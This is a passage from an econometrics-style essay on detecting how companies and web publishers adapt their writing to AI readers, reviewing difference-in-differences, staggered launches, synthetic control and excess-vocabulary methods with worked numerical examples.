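where k is how much the company cares about its stock price, c is the cost of slanting (such as lawsuits), Σ₀ is how uncertain the company's value is, and Σ is how much noise a machine adds when it reads the report. Cleaner formatting reduces Σ and so makes slanting more worthwhile, because the machine trades more aggressively on what it reads. Tidy tables are harmless in themselves, but in this model they increase the payoff from a misleading tone.

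The data fit the predictions about k and c. The fall in Loughran–McDonald words relative to Harvard words was about a third larger at companies that were about to need a lot of outside funding than at others, although this difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.07, one-tailed). The fall was 40% smaller in the industries with the highest risk of lawsuits than in other industries (p = 0.03, one-tailed). A rival explanation would also have to account for these differences.

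Cao and colleagues also found that scores from the new list became worse at predicting stock returns after 2011. This is consistent with companies gaming the scores, but trading signals also often stop working after publication because other investors start using them.

### Why parallel lines are weak proof

Cao and colleagues plotted the gap between the two lists over time for the third of reports with the most machine downloads and the third with the fewest. The lines moved together until 2011, after which the heavily downloaded reports used relatively fewer words from the new list. The pattern was similar when they compared the top quarter with all other reports.

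The graph is a little less persuasive than it looks. It sets each group's word measures to 1 in 2010, so the lines have to meet just before the event. It also regroups the reports each year, so a line can move because the companies in the group have changed. In the regression with company effects, more machine downloads were already associated with fewer words from the new list before 2011, and this association was a bit over a quarter as strong as the later one.

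Even perfectly parallel lines before the event can't rule out a shock that arrives at the same time as the event and affects one group more. A slow drift could also go undetected. Suppose the gap between the two groups was already changing by 0.2 words a year for unrelated reasons, or 0.6 words over three years. If each yearly estimate has a margin of error of 0.8 words, a test would probably miss the drift and the lines would look parallel. Five years after the event, the drift would have contributed a full word, which is half of the effect in the invented table.

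The economist Jonathan Roth showed that tests for earlier trends often miss drifts large enough to matter. He also showed that trusting only studies that pass such a test can worsen the bias, because some pass by luck.

Ashesh Rambachan and Roth developed a more useful approach. Instead of assuming that the trends would have stayed parallel, a researcher assumes a limit on how badly they could have diverged:

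largest yearly drift after the event ≤ M × largest yearly drift before the event

The researcher then calculates which effects are possible for different values of M. The estimated fall in the invented table is 2 words. Suppose that before the event the gap never moved by more than 0.5 words in a year. With M = 1, it can drift by at most 0.5 words a year after the event, so if the fall was measured after one year, the true fall is between 1.5 and 2.5 words. If the fall of 2 appeared only after four years, the drift could have reached 2 words, and the true fall could be anything from 0 to 4. In real calculations, sampling error makes these ranges wider. A reader can then decide whether M = 1 is reasonable, given what else was happening. Another version of the method limits how much the trend's slope can change from one year to the next, which suits a steady drift better.

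The 2022 draft has no analysis of this kind. One would be valuable because the period after the event runs from 2012 to 2016, long enough for small yearly drifts to add up.

### Other things that happened around 2011

Loughran and McDonald's paper was online from 2009, two years before the journal printed it. Cao and colleagues note this and add that other papers had cited it only 10 times before 2011, compared with 243 times by 2013, but academic citations are a poor guide to what hedge funds know. If some companies reacted early, the "before" period already includes some adaptation, which would probably make the estimate too small. The early release is a bigger problem for their argument that the date is nearly random because finance papers take unpredictable amounts of time to get published. If trading firms could have used the list in 2009, the date they adopted it matters more than the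 journal's schedule, and outsiders don't know when that was.

People could also use the list. An analyst who runs it through software is operating an AI reader, but a company's advisers might have read the paper, learned that investors dislike certain words, and cut them to please human investors. Cao and colleagues allow for this by including other downloads and the number of analysts in the equation. They also include company size, since machines download more reports from larger companies.

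This reply is weaker than it seems, because the equation allows only one company characteristic, machine downloads, to have a different relationship with negative words after 2011. Large companies have bigger legal and communications departments, which may have heard about the list sooner. If so, large companies would have started avoiding the words in 2012 for reasons unrelated to machines, and β₁ would include part of that change. The company effect removes only differences that stay constant, so it wouldn't correct this. A simple fix would be to multiply size, analysts and other downloads by "post" as well and check whether the effect measured by β₁ remains, but the draft reports no such test.

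Between 2009 and 2011, the SEC also phased in a rule that required companies to provide their financial statements in a machine-readable format. Cao and colleagues describe the rule but don't test whether it explains their results. It could matter because companies responded to it by disclosing more detail, according to research by Elizabeth Blankespoor that *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) cites. More detail means more neutral words, which would lower the share of negative words from both lists. Enough neutral text to cut the share of Loughran–McDonald words by 5% would also cut the share of Harvard words by 5%, or 2 per 1,000, but the Harvard share didn't fall. The rule also doesn't explain most of the improvement in formatting, since the average formatting score rose steeply until 2008, before the rule existed, and leveled off around 2011.

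The financial crisis is the most serious alternative, in my reading of the evidence, so it is worth comparing closely with the data.

The ten words whose frequency per report fell most include "restructuring", "termination", "restatement" and "misstatement". Companies may have used these words less because fewer were restructuring or correcting their accounts as the economy recovered. The ranking compares all reports from 2004–2010 with all reports from 2012–2016, so it doesn't link the fall to machine readers.

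The Harvard list is a poor placebo for this rival explanation, because most of its words are neutral in finance and would barely change even if the explanation were true. A company that recovers from a bad year stops writing about restatements but still reports liabilities. Its use of Loughran–McDonald words would fall while its use of Harvard words stayed about the same, which is close to what Cao and colleagues found. To explain their result, the recovery would also have to be stronger at companies with many machine readers. That is plausible, because machines download more reports from companies with heavily traded stocks, and the crisis may have hit those companies harder.

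Cao and colleagues respond by controlling for bad events, and their estimates hardly change. Their text lists restructurings among these events, but the results table includes only misstatements, bankruptcies and forced departures of chief executives, so the most common of the declining words remains untested. The decline of words like "always" and "must" also counts against the crisis explanation, since they don't describe bad news, as does the BERT test, which covers years long after the crisis. A more direct test would include only companies that restructured and check whether those with many machine readers increasingly described the restructuring in words that aren't on the list.

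### Studies since ChatGPT

*Reading Is Not Using* cites this result as established, without rerunning the test. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* mentions a 2026 study by Engel that extends the idea from words to tags, linking how companies tag their data to how much of their stock AI-equipped investors own.

Bertomeu's *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* uses the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the dated event and finds that companies whose information is processed more by AI then reduced their voluntary disclosure. The proposed reason is that chatbots sometimes make things up, so investors put less trust in what a chatbot tells them about a company, and the company gains less by disclosing moderately good news. Made-up information also makes it easier for a company to hide bad news by staying silent. A word count would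 miss this kind of adaptation because the withheld text never appears in any report.

The original test would be harder to repeat on recent reports because many companies now draft with AI. Esade's *When AI writes risk* reports a 38% rise in AI-generated sentences in US companies' risk disclosures after ChatGPT's launch, and *More Than Human* finds that AI-generated language in earnings calls is relatively positive. Negative words could therefore become rarer even at companies that have never thought about machine readers.

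## Comparison groups for the age of AI search

Few websites publish download logs like the SEC's, and it has become harder to find writers whose work AI systems don't read. Google's AI Overviews expanded from seven countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025 (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*).

Exposure still varies in a few useful ways. Google keeps some content out of AI Overviews by policy. It also launched them at different times in different countries and languages. Some websites also block AI companies' crawlers.

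### Communities that AI Overviews leave out

Google's policies bar sexually explicit content from AI Overviews but not from ordinary search results. AI Overviews may therefore cite ordinary Reddit communities but not those labeled "not safe for work" (NSFW). Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, compared 70,683 ordinary communities with 34,329 NSFW ones from January 2024 to July 2025. They dated the change to August 15, 2024, when Google expanded AI Overviews from the United States to six more countries. The table shows average daily comments per community.

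| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary communities | 105.4 | 114.5 | +9.2 |
| NSFW communities | 32.3 | 28.8 | −3.4 |
| Difference | 73.1 | 85.7 | +12.6 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is a gain of 12.6 comments, or 12.0% of the earlier level in ordinary communities. The number of people commenting rose by 12.4%. Over a quarter of the estimated gain in comments comes from the decline in NSFW communities. The result also depends on whether changes are measured in comments or in percentages. Comments rose 8.7% in ordinary communities and fell 10.7% in NSFW ones, so the relative gain would be about 22%.

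The policy seems to hold in practice. Zhang and colleagues typed 1,000 Reddit post titles into Google by hand, half of them from NSFW communities. The 500 titles from NSFW communities produced 190 AI Overviews, none of which cited NSFW content.

The gains largely disappeared after August 2025, when Google launched AI Mode worldwide. AI Mode lets people ask follow-up questions instead of reading a fixed summary, so they have less need to visit Reddit. Before it launched, communities built around advice and personal experience had gained 9.5 more daily comments than communities that people mostly browse for information. This advantage disappeared after the launch, and by November 2025 the overall effect was indistinguishable from zero. The age checks Reddit introduced in the UK in July 2025 are an unlikely explanation, because they should have reduced NSFW activity and made the effect look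 larger.

The estimate is fairly sensitive to drift. The gain in comments stops being statistically significant once the limit M from the previous section exceeds 0.3, so it would not be significant if drift were as large as the largest seen before August 2024. Some of that earlier drift may be an effect of AI Overviews, which reached all US users in May. Moving the start date to May lowers the estimate to 10.1%.

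### The same article in three languages

Americans got AI Overviews by default in May 2024, but people in Germany and France did not get them by default that year. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this difference to study traffic to Wikipedia. It compares English articles with the German or French versions of the same articles, which holds the topic constant. The German comparison has 499,927 pairs of articles and the French one has 530,873. The outcome is monthly visits from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024.

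After April 2024, search visits fell by 15.7% for the English articles and 10.8% for their German versions. Dividing the share of visits the English articles kept (84.3%) by the share the German ones kept (89.2%) gives a relative fall of 5.45%. The French comparison gives 4.82%. The average of the two corresponds to about 100 million fewer search visits to English Wikipedia per month. Without a comparison group, someone might have attributed the whole 15.7% fall to AI Overviews, although visits to the German versions fell by about two-thirds as much.

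Language is only a rough guide to exposure, because about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. The effect on people who saw an AI Overview was probably larger than 5%.

The choice of comparison language also matters a lot. A comparison with Japanese articles, which ends in July 2024 because Japan got AI Overviews in August, gives a fall of 16.5%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat this as support only for the direction of the effect, since the Japanese edition has a different audience and the period is shorter. That seems fair, but it leaves the size of the effect less certain than the similar German and French figures suggest. The German and French results hold only for drift up to M = 0.40 and M = 0.35, respectively. Xu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both cite Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's study as finding a fall of about 15%, well above the estimates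 in its October 2026 version.

### From traffic to content

Neither study measures adaptation. One counts comments and commenters on Reddit, and the other counts visits to Wikipedia. These counts can change even if nobody adapts their writing to AI Overviews. But the studies do provide two groups that differ in exposure and a date when the difference began. A researcher could use the same groups and date but measure a feature of the content instead.

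On Reddit, the outcome could be the share of posts that name a product and include a figure or a comparison, since AI readers seem to favor facts that are easy to extract. If sellers write for AI Overviews, this share should rise more in ordinary communities than in NSFW ones after August 2024. Several things could spoil the test:

- The new commenters may simply write differently from the old ones. Following only people who posted both before and after the launch would avoid this.
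- Many NSFW communities mainly share images, so they may have too little text to compare. The test would have to use the ones with real discussions.
- Google's policy applies only to Google. Someone may write in an NSFW community for a different company's chatbot.
- Moderators remove promotional posts, as they did on r/biohackers, so the surviving posts would understate the attempts.

Wikipedia's volunteers have little to gain from a chatbot's citation, so the language comparison would work better on company websites. A hotel chain, for instance, may have an English and a German page for the same hotel. A researcher could use archived copies from before and after May 2024 to check whether question-and-answer blocks spread faster on the English pages.

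Translation is the main threat here, because a company that writes in English and then translates will carry its adaptations into German. ChatGPT was available in Germany throughout, so the test could detect only adaptation to AI Overviews. Publishers may also need more time to rewrite their pages than the months between the American and European launches.

### Sites that block AI crawlers

A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell particular crawlers not to visit. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, followed 30 large news sites. Starting in mid-2023, about three-quarters of them blocked an OpenAI crawler. In the six weeks after a site first blocked AI crawlers, its weekly visits fell by about 7% relative to sites that never blocked them or had not yet done so.

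The same test could be applied to content by checking whether sites stop adding chatbot-friendly features once they block the crawlers. However, websites choose whether to block, so those that do may differ from those that don't. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 16.9% of reputable news sites actively blocked both of the Anthropic crawlers it tested, compared with 9.8% of misinformation sites. Zhao and Berman found that recent changes in traffic did not predict when a site would block, which makes this less of a concern for a study of traffic. A study of content could still be biased, since a publisher worried about AI might block the crawlers and redesign its pages in the same month.

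Zhao and Berman compared page features on news sites with those on the 100 largest retail sites, rather than comparing blockers with non-blockers. After ChatGPT's release, interactive elements such as buttons and forms increased by 68% on news pages relative to retail pages, while the tags that mark articles and sections fell by 31%. They suggest that publishers are moving toward formats that language models can't easily copy. This would count as adaptation, but its purpose would be to make the page harder for AI to replace. However, subscription prompts and cookie notices also add buttons. Retailers are a doubtful comparison group because they have a lot to gain from shopping chatbots and may have been changing their own pages.

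Opt-outs from Google's AI Overviews may soon provide a better source of variation. Stan (2026) reports in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that the UK's competition authority ordered Google in June 2026 to let publishers opt out without losing their search ranking, and that Google plans to offer the controls worldwide. A publisher that opts out would keep its ordinary search audience, unlike one that blocks Google's crawler altogether.

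Publishers that opt out will still be a selected group. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reports that new deals with Google prevent some publishers from opting out. Google first tested the opt-out controls on a limited number of UK sites, according to CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026). If Google had picked those sites at random from publishers who wanted to opt out, the publishers still waiting for the controls would be an excellent comparison group.

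### When launches are staggered

When AI Overviews launch in different countries at different times, each country can serve as a comparison for the others until its own launch. But a simple regression on such data can give misleading estimates. Suppose a launch leads publishers to add 2 statistics per page in the period it happens and 4 more in the next period, as more publishers adopt the practice. Country A gets the launch in period 2, Country B gets it in period 3, and nothing else changes.

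| Statistics per page | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Country B | 10 | 10 | 12 |

From period 1 to period 2, A gains 2 and B gains nothing, so the estimated effect is 2, which is correct. From period 2 to period 3, B gains 2 from its own launch while A gains 4 from the delayed effect of its earlier launch, so comparing B with A gives an estimated effect of −2 for B.

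The usual regression has a constant for each country, a constant for each period and a single number for the effect. In this example, it averages the good comparison with the bad one and gives an effect of exactly zero, although the launch increased statistics in both countries. This would not happen if the effect appeared all at once and then stayed constant, but it probably grows gradually, because publishers need time to notice a new AI reader and rewrite their pages.

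The standard remedy, from the economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna, never uses a group as a comparison after its own launch. For a group that gets the launch in period g, the effect in a later period t is

effect(g, t) = average change from g − 1 to t in that group − average change from g − 1 to t in groups still without the launch at t

The researcher calculates this for every group and period and averages the results. In the example, the method gives an effect of 2 for Country A in period 2 but no estimate for period 3, because both countries have had the launch by then. If a third country had still not had the launch and stayed at 10 statistics per page throughout, the method would give the correct period 3 effects of 6 for A and 2 for B.

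Zhao and Berman used this method because their news sites blocked crawlers in different weeks, and they also ran the simple regression. The two methods gave almost the same results with two of their three sources of traffic data. With the third, Semrush, the estimated fall in traffic was about 4% using the simple regression and nearly 7% using the other method. The Wikipedia study avoids the problem because neither Germany nor France had AI Overviews by default during the months it covers.

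### Blending a comparison group

Sometimes a blend of several groups is a good match when no single group is. Synthetic control gives each unaffected series a weight that can't be negative, and the weights must add up to one. A researcher chooses the weights that best reproduce the affected series before the event, then keeps them fixed.

Suppose that before AI readers arrived, 10% of travel pages had a question-and-answer block, compared with 8% of gardening pages and 16% of legal pages. Suppose also that AI readers don't use gardening or legal pages. A blend of three-quarters gardening and one-quarter legal pages matches the 10% for travel. If gardening pages later reach 9% and legal pages 20%, the blend predicts 11.75% for travel. An actual figure of 18% would imply an effect of 6.25 percentage points. A real study would match the series over many dates, because it is too easy to find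 a blend that matches on a single date.

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) used synthetic control to test whether people say certain words more often because ChatGPT favors them. The 2026 revision covers 824,634 podcast episodes, chosen for unscripted conversation. For "delve", it compares the monthly share of episodes in which someone says the word with that of a blend of other words, called donors, whose use had followed a similar path in the six years before ChatGPT's release.

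The donors must not be affected by ChatGPT, so Yakura and colleagues excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because people might say "delve" in place of them. They also excluded words that ChatGPT uses much more or less often than people do. Of the remaining words, they took the 100 whose history was most similar to that of "delve" and used the method to calculate the weights.

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than its blend between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95% interval from 22% to 63%. To check whether this was due to chance, the researchers repeated the analysis for each of the 100 donor words as though ChatGPT overused it. None departed from its own blend as much as "delve" did, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. In a sample of podcasts on all subjects, the rise was 9%.

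"Delve" began to decline around mid-2024, as people came to see the word as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI's newer models used it less. In the last six months of data, ending in April 2026, the word was less common than its blend in both samples, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and by 35% in the general sample. A study that compared only 2022 with 2026 would have missed the earlier rise.

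Podcast guests who say "delve" are probably not tailoring their speech to AI readers, so their use of the word is evidence of AI's influence on people rather than of adaptation. The method could still work for web pages, using as donors either page features that AI readers don't reward or subjects on which AI Overviews rarely appear. However, the features most similar to the one under study tend to give the best forecasts but are also the most likely to be affected. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT could have shifted the use of every word, including their donors.

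### When the comparison group adapts too

The damage from an affected comparison group is easy to calculate. Suppose AI readers increase the share of pages with statistics by τ (tau) percentage points in the exposed group, and by a fraction κ (kappa) of that in the comparison group. If the groups would otherwise have changed equally, the estimate is

τ − κτ = (1 − κ)τ

If the true effect is 10 points and κ is 0.6, the estimate is 4 points. If everyone adapts equally, κ is 1 and the estimate is zero, however large τ is. If the comparison group moves in the opposite direction, for example because its most eager optimizers leave for the exposed group, κ is negative and the estimate is too large.

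A larger sample doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of (1 − κ)τ more precise. And κ will probably grow as AI readers spread, which can make the trend misleading as well. With invented numbers:

| | True effect τ | κ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 points | 0.1 | 3.6 points |
| 2025 | 8 points | 0.5 | 4.0 points |
| 2026 | 12 points | 0.8 | 2.4 points |

The true effect triples while the estimate falls by a third. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that writing for AI readers was becoming less common.

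A researcher with a plausible range for κ can divide the estimate by 1 − κ to get a range for the true effect. An estimate of 4 points implies a true effect of 4 points if κ is 0, 10 if κ is 0.6 and 20 if κ is 0.8.

Data on exposure can suggest a range for κ. In March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches from a US location and got an AI Overview for 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others. A researcher could therefore compare pages that answer questions with other pages on the same sites. If publishers adapted each page in proportion to how often AI Overviews appear for it, κ would be 9.5/64.7, or about 0.15, and the estimate would capture 85% of the true effect. If they applied one new template to the whole site, κ would be close to 1 and the comparison would show almost no effect.

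An estimate near zero can thus mean that nobody adapted or that everybody did. Comparing both groups with their own pages from before AI readers arrived helps distinguish these cases. If neither group has changed, widespread adaptation is unlikely. If both have gained 10 points, everybody may have adapted, but a shared fashion or writing tool could also explain the gain.

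## Measuring drift in word use across a corpus

Comparison groups become less useful as everyone adapts. Researchers can instead compare a corpus (a collection of texts) with its own past by working out how often a word would have appeared if earlier trends had continued. Epidemiologists used the same idea to estimate excess deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic.

*Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to words to estimate how many scientists write with AI, and most later studies have had the same aim. These studies don't measure writing for AI readers, but the same calculations could do so with different markers. A marker is a word or feature whose frequency is tracked as a sign of AI writing or of adaptation to AI readers.

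### Excess vocabulary

Kobak and colleagues took 14.4 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to mid-2024 and calculated the share that contained each word in each year. They projected a word's 2024 frequency from 2021 and 2022, skipping 2023 because ChatGPT could already have affected it:

expected 2024 frequency = 2022 frequency + 2 × (2022 frequency − 2021 frequency)

If a word became less common between 2021 and 2022, they used the 2022 frequency unchanged. This raises the expected frequency and lowers the estimated excess.

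"Delves" was 28 times as common in 2024 as expected. "Potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than expected. If AI tools alone pushed "potential" above its trend, they must have affected at least 4.5% of abstracts. The true share could be much higher, since a tool can edit an abstract without adding that word.

Kobak and colleagues also ran the calculation on earlier years as a placebo test. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its projection by more than one percentage point. Some words did during the pandemic, but nearly all of them were content words, such as "respiratory". In 2024, 319 of the 382 excess words were style words, which fit any topic. The researchers sorted the words into content and style without seeing which year each came from.

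### From a gap to a share of documents

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, get more out of the same gap. For a given word, let q be the share of documents that contain it, and p the share expected without AI. Let β (beta) be the share of documents written with some help from AI, and a the share of those that contain the word. Then

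q = (1 − β) × p + β × a

and therefore β = (q − p)/(a − p). Nobody can observe a, but it can't be more than 1, so

β ≥ (q − p)/(1 − p)

In December 2025, 50% of the abstracts contained the word "these". A straight line fitted to the 60 months from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. Dividing the gap of 17 percentage points by the 67% of abstracts predicted not to contain the word gives a lower bound of about 25% on the share of abstracts that were AI-assisted. The bound is higher than the gap because some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway and so don't add to the gap.

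The formula assumes that AI users would otherwise have used the word as often as everyone else, which may not be true. In 2022, one set of markers appeared in 92% of papers from mostly English-speaking countries but 79% of papers from other countries, where scientists later used AI much more. If AI users would have written "these" in only 25% of their abstracts, the bound drops to 0.17/0.75, or 23%. The simple 17-point gap doesn't depend on this assumption.

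Counting documents that contain at least one word from a set, rather than one particular word, raises the bound. Kobak and colleagues combined 222 style words, each found in fewer than about 1% of abstracts, and got a gap of 11.1 percentage points. A separate set of ten common words gave a gap of 11.0 points.

Holzwarth and colleagues started with the rarest of 379 markers and tried larger and larger sets. With a large set, nearly every AI-assisted document contains at least one marker, so a is close to 1 and the bound is close to β. But p also gets close to 1, so a small error in p changes the bound a lot. If q is 0.99, the bound is 80% when p is 0.95 but 67% when p is 0.97. They therefore discarded any set with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points and took the highest remaining bound as their estimate.

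They applied this to 1,194,287 biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025 and estimated that 89% of those published in December 2025 showed AI vocabulary. They also tested the method on simulated texts, 100,000 per year, where they knew the true share, and the estimate was always within two percentage points of it. These tests confirm the arithmetic but not the projection, because the simulation gave the method the correct frequencies for text without AI, apart from sampling noise. With real papers, those frequencies come from extending a trend line by three years.

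Changes in text length can also distort the estimate. In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) applied the same estimator to the full text of astronomy papers. With 38 AI markers, it put AI use in 2025 at 47%. With ten neutral words, such as "galaxy" and "redshift", it gave 51% when it should have given zero. The typical paper had grown from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once.

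This casts some doubt on the 89% figure. Holzwarth and colleagues also analyzed random 255-word passages, which keeps length roughly constant. For December 2025, they estimated AI use in 68% of passages from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections. These figures seem more reliable, although they describe passages rather than whole papers.

### Mixture models

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) introduced a different method and applied it to peer reviews. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, later used it on 1,121,912 papers. It requires two samples of text, one by humans and one by AI. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) describes the steps:

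1. Take text that humans wrote and have a language model paraphrase it.
2. Use the word frequencies in each version to calculate how probable any sentence x is in human text, P(x), and in AI text, Q(x).
3. Treat the corpus under study as a blend in which a share α (alpha) of the sentences come from AI.
4. Find the α that makes the observed sentences most probable, by maximizing the sum of log[(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)] over all sentences.

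For example, suppose a word appears in 10% of human sentences, 40% of AI sentences and 16% of sentences in the corpus. Then α, the share of AI sentences in the corpus, is (16 − 10)/(40 − 10), or 20%. If scientists prompt their models differently, so that the word appears in only 22% of the AI sentences they use, α is (16 − 10)/(22 − 10), or 50%.

The choice of sample text seems to matter just as much in practice. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two studies of the same kind of computer science abstracts from early 2024, one of which estimated AI use at 18% and the other at 35%. The higher estimate comes from *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (Geng and Trotta, 2024). Geng and Trotta made their AI sample by giving GPT-3.5 real abstracts with the prompt "revise the following sentences", and they say the 35% depends on this choice.

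For *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Lee (2026) had language models produce 1,437 Korean abstracts under 16 prompt conditions and compared them with real ones. If scientists had models draft their abstracts, the comparison implies that 77% to 97% of abstracts in 2026 were AI-assisted. If they had models rewrite existing drafts, the estimate is 66% to 90%, based on two of the main markers. Light polishing could not have produced the observed vocabulary even if every scientist had used it.

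A mixture model gives an estimate instead of a lower bound, and it doesn't need a projected trend. However, it assumes that human writing still resembles the human sample, which usually dates from before ChatGPT.

### Choosing markers that AI readers reward

To detect publishers adapting their writing for chatbots, an observer would track features that AI readers reward, such as quotations, statistics, definitions and comparisons. Features that AI readers penalize, such as keyword stuffing, could serve as markers that become less frequent as publishers adapt. Words associated with AI-generated text, such as "delve", may never appear in a publisher's writing even if it is meant for chatbots.

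The observer could collect archived pages of one kind, such as hotel pages, fit each feature's trend from the period before AI readers mattered, and project it forward. The gap between the projected and current frequency would again give a lower bound, this time on the share of pages that changed for any new reason. Hardly anything except AI tools would make "delves" 28 times as common, but publishers have many reasons to add a question-and-answer block, so writing for AI readers may account for little or none of that share.

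Suppose 40% of hotel pages have such a block today. The table uses invented numbers to show how the bound on adaptation depends on what else might have raised the expected share.

| What would have happened without AI readers | Expected share p | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier trend continues | 22% | 23% |
| AI writing tools also add some blocks | 34% | 9% |
| Hotels also copy a fashionable page design | 40% | 0% |

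An observer who used only the first row would report that at least 23% of pages had adapted, when perhaps none had. The observer can partly correct for the effect of AI writing tools by asking language models to write ordinary hotel pages, without mentioning AI readers, and then dropping every marker that the models add unprompted.

Combining markers is also riskier here, because a page counts if it has any of them and each added marker has its own alternative explanations. Choosing the set with the highest bound, as Holzwarth and colleagues did, could then select the markers that changed most for reasons unrelated to optimization.

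The mix of pages has to stay comparable too. Lee found apparent thirtyfold increases in a year before ChatGPT, partly because the set of journals in the data had changed. On the web, new sites or accounts could shift the averages even if existing writers changed nothing.

### Drift without a list of markers

An observer who doesn't know what to look for can measure how much the language has changed overall. One common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the word frequencies of two corpora. If P(w) and Q(w) are the shares of all words that are the word w in each corpus, and M(w) is the average of the two, the divergence is

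½ × Σ P(w) × log₂[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ × Σ Q(w) × log₂[Q(w)/M(w)]

where Σ means adding up over all words. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the corpora have no words in common. For example, if a language had only two words, and their shares changed from 50% each to 25% and 75%, the divergence would be about 0.05.

*Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) reports divergences of 0.37 to 0.38 between phases of Bangladesh's July Uprising. These numbers are hard to interpret alone because two samples from the same week would also differ, especially if they were small and contained many rare words. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this problem by shuffling the dates and measuring again. Texts that were actually close in time were more alike than texts placed together by the shuffle, so at least some of the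 measured change was related to time.

The divergence also barely changes when the frequency of a rare marker changes. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) studied 14,262 papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Between 2022 and 2024, "delve" rose from 0.07 to 0.64 uses per 10,000 words. This ninefold increase would add only about 0.00002 to the divergence, far less than an ordinary change of topic would.

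A second approach is to train a classifier to tell old texts from new ones. Kosch and colleagues trained one to separate papers published before 2024 from later ones, using the frequencies of 157 function words, such as "of" and "while", in papers from 2021 to 2026. Given one random paper from each period, it would rank the newer one as more likely to be new 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a placebo split at 2014, the figure was 58%. The classifier's weights also show which words changed, with "of" becoming less common and "across" more common.

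This kind of classifier needs no examples of optimization, unlike a detector of optimized pages. But it can't show why the texts changed or how many writers changed, and it will use anything that reveals a text's date. Kosch and colleagues had to remove a publisher's permission notice, which they found in 20 of 25 sampled papers from 2020 but only 6% of papers from 2019. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), the phrases that increased most in real papers include "uniquely identify individual people". These phrases look like answers to a compliance checklist rather than AI style. Cookie notices and new page templates could cause the same problem on the web.

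Change-point tests estimate when a series changed course. Kosch and colleagues fitted one straight line before each possible break year and another after it, then chose the year that gave the best overall fit. For the share of long words, that year was 2021. CHI 2024 was the first edition whose authors could have used ChatGPT widely, so something else must have started the change. One possible cause is that the conference replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, though the shift was about the same size in short and long papers.

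This procedure always returns a date, even for a series with no real break. To check how stable each date was, Kosch and colleagues drew 400 new random samples of the papers and repeated the search on each. In 95% of the samples, the break for long words was again 2021. For hedging words, such as "may", only 24% of the samples gave the same year, and plausible dates ranged from 1986 to 2003.

Gradual adoption can also hide a change. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) examined 146,239 press releases from US congressional offices and found that em dash use was flat through 2024 and then rose in 2025. A test that compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release would average the rise with two flat years. In CHI papers, function words changed less from 2022 to 2023 than between any other consecutive editions, but they changed more from 2016 to 2026 than over any other ten-year span.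 A monitor that compared only neighboring years would have missed the longer-term change.

### False alarms

Kobak and colleagues examined about 26,600 words. With a 5% chance of a false alarm for each word, about 1,330 would look significant even if no word's use had changed. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

This isn't enough for a large corpus, where even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news from before and after ChatGPT and found significant changes in all 34 languages even after the correction. It attributes this partly to sample size. According to Lee, the AI-favored words had become less common in eight of those languages.

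Testing for changes at placebo dates can catch many false alarms. Brogly (2025), in *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?*, tested 175 style features in 451 million headlines and links for lasting changes after the release of ChatGPT or Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The placebo dates were the releases of earlier language models that few people used. Of the features that changed after ChatGPT or Copilot, 91 had also changed significantly after these earlier releases, and only 13 passed the placebo check.

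Lee repeated the projections for placebo years before ChatGPT and found a false excess of up to 2.2 percentage points, so an excess has to be larger than that to count. Another check is to compare the markers with equally common words. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this for eight AI-favored words in talks at a machine learning conference. Use of these words had increased by 5.8 standard deviations more than the average for similarly common groups of words.

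Choosing marker words and measuring them in the same sample exaggerates the change, because the words with the largest excess rank highest partly by luck. Lee chose markers using half of the journals and measured them in the other half, which gave a lower bound of 33.0% for Korean abstracts in 2026. Saad and Ting chose 34 words using data from 2023 and 2024, then checked them in 2025 and 2026. All but two were still at least 20% more common than expected.

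### Why projections age

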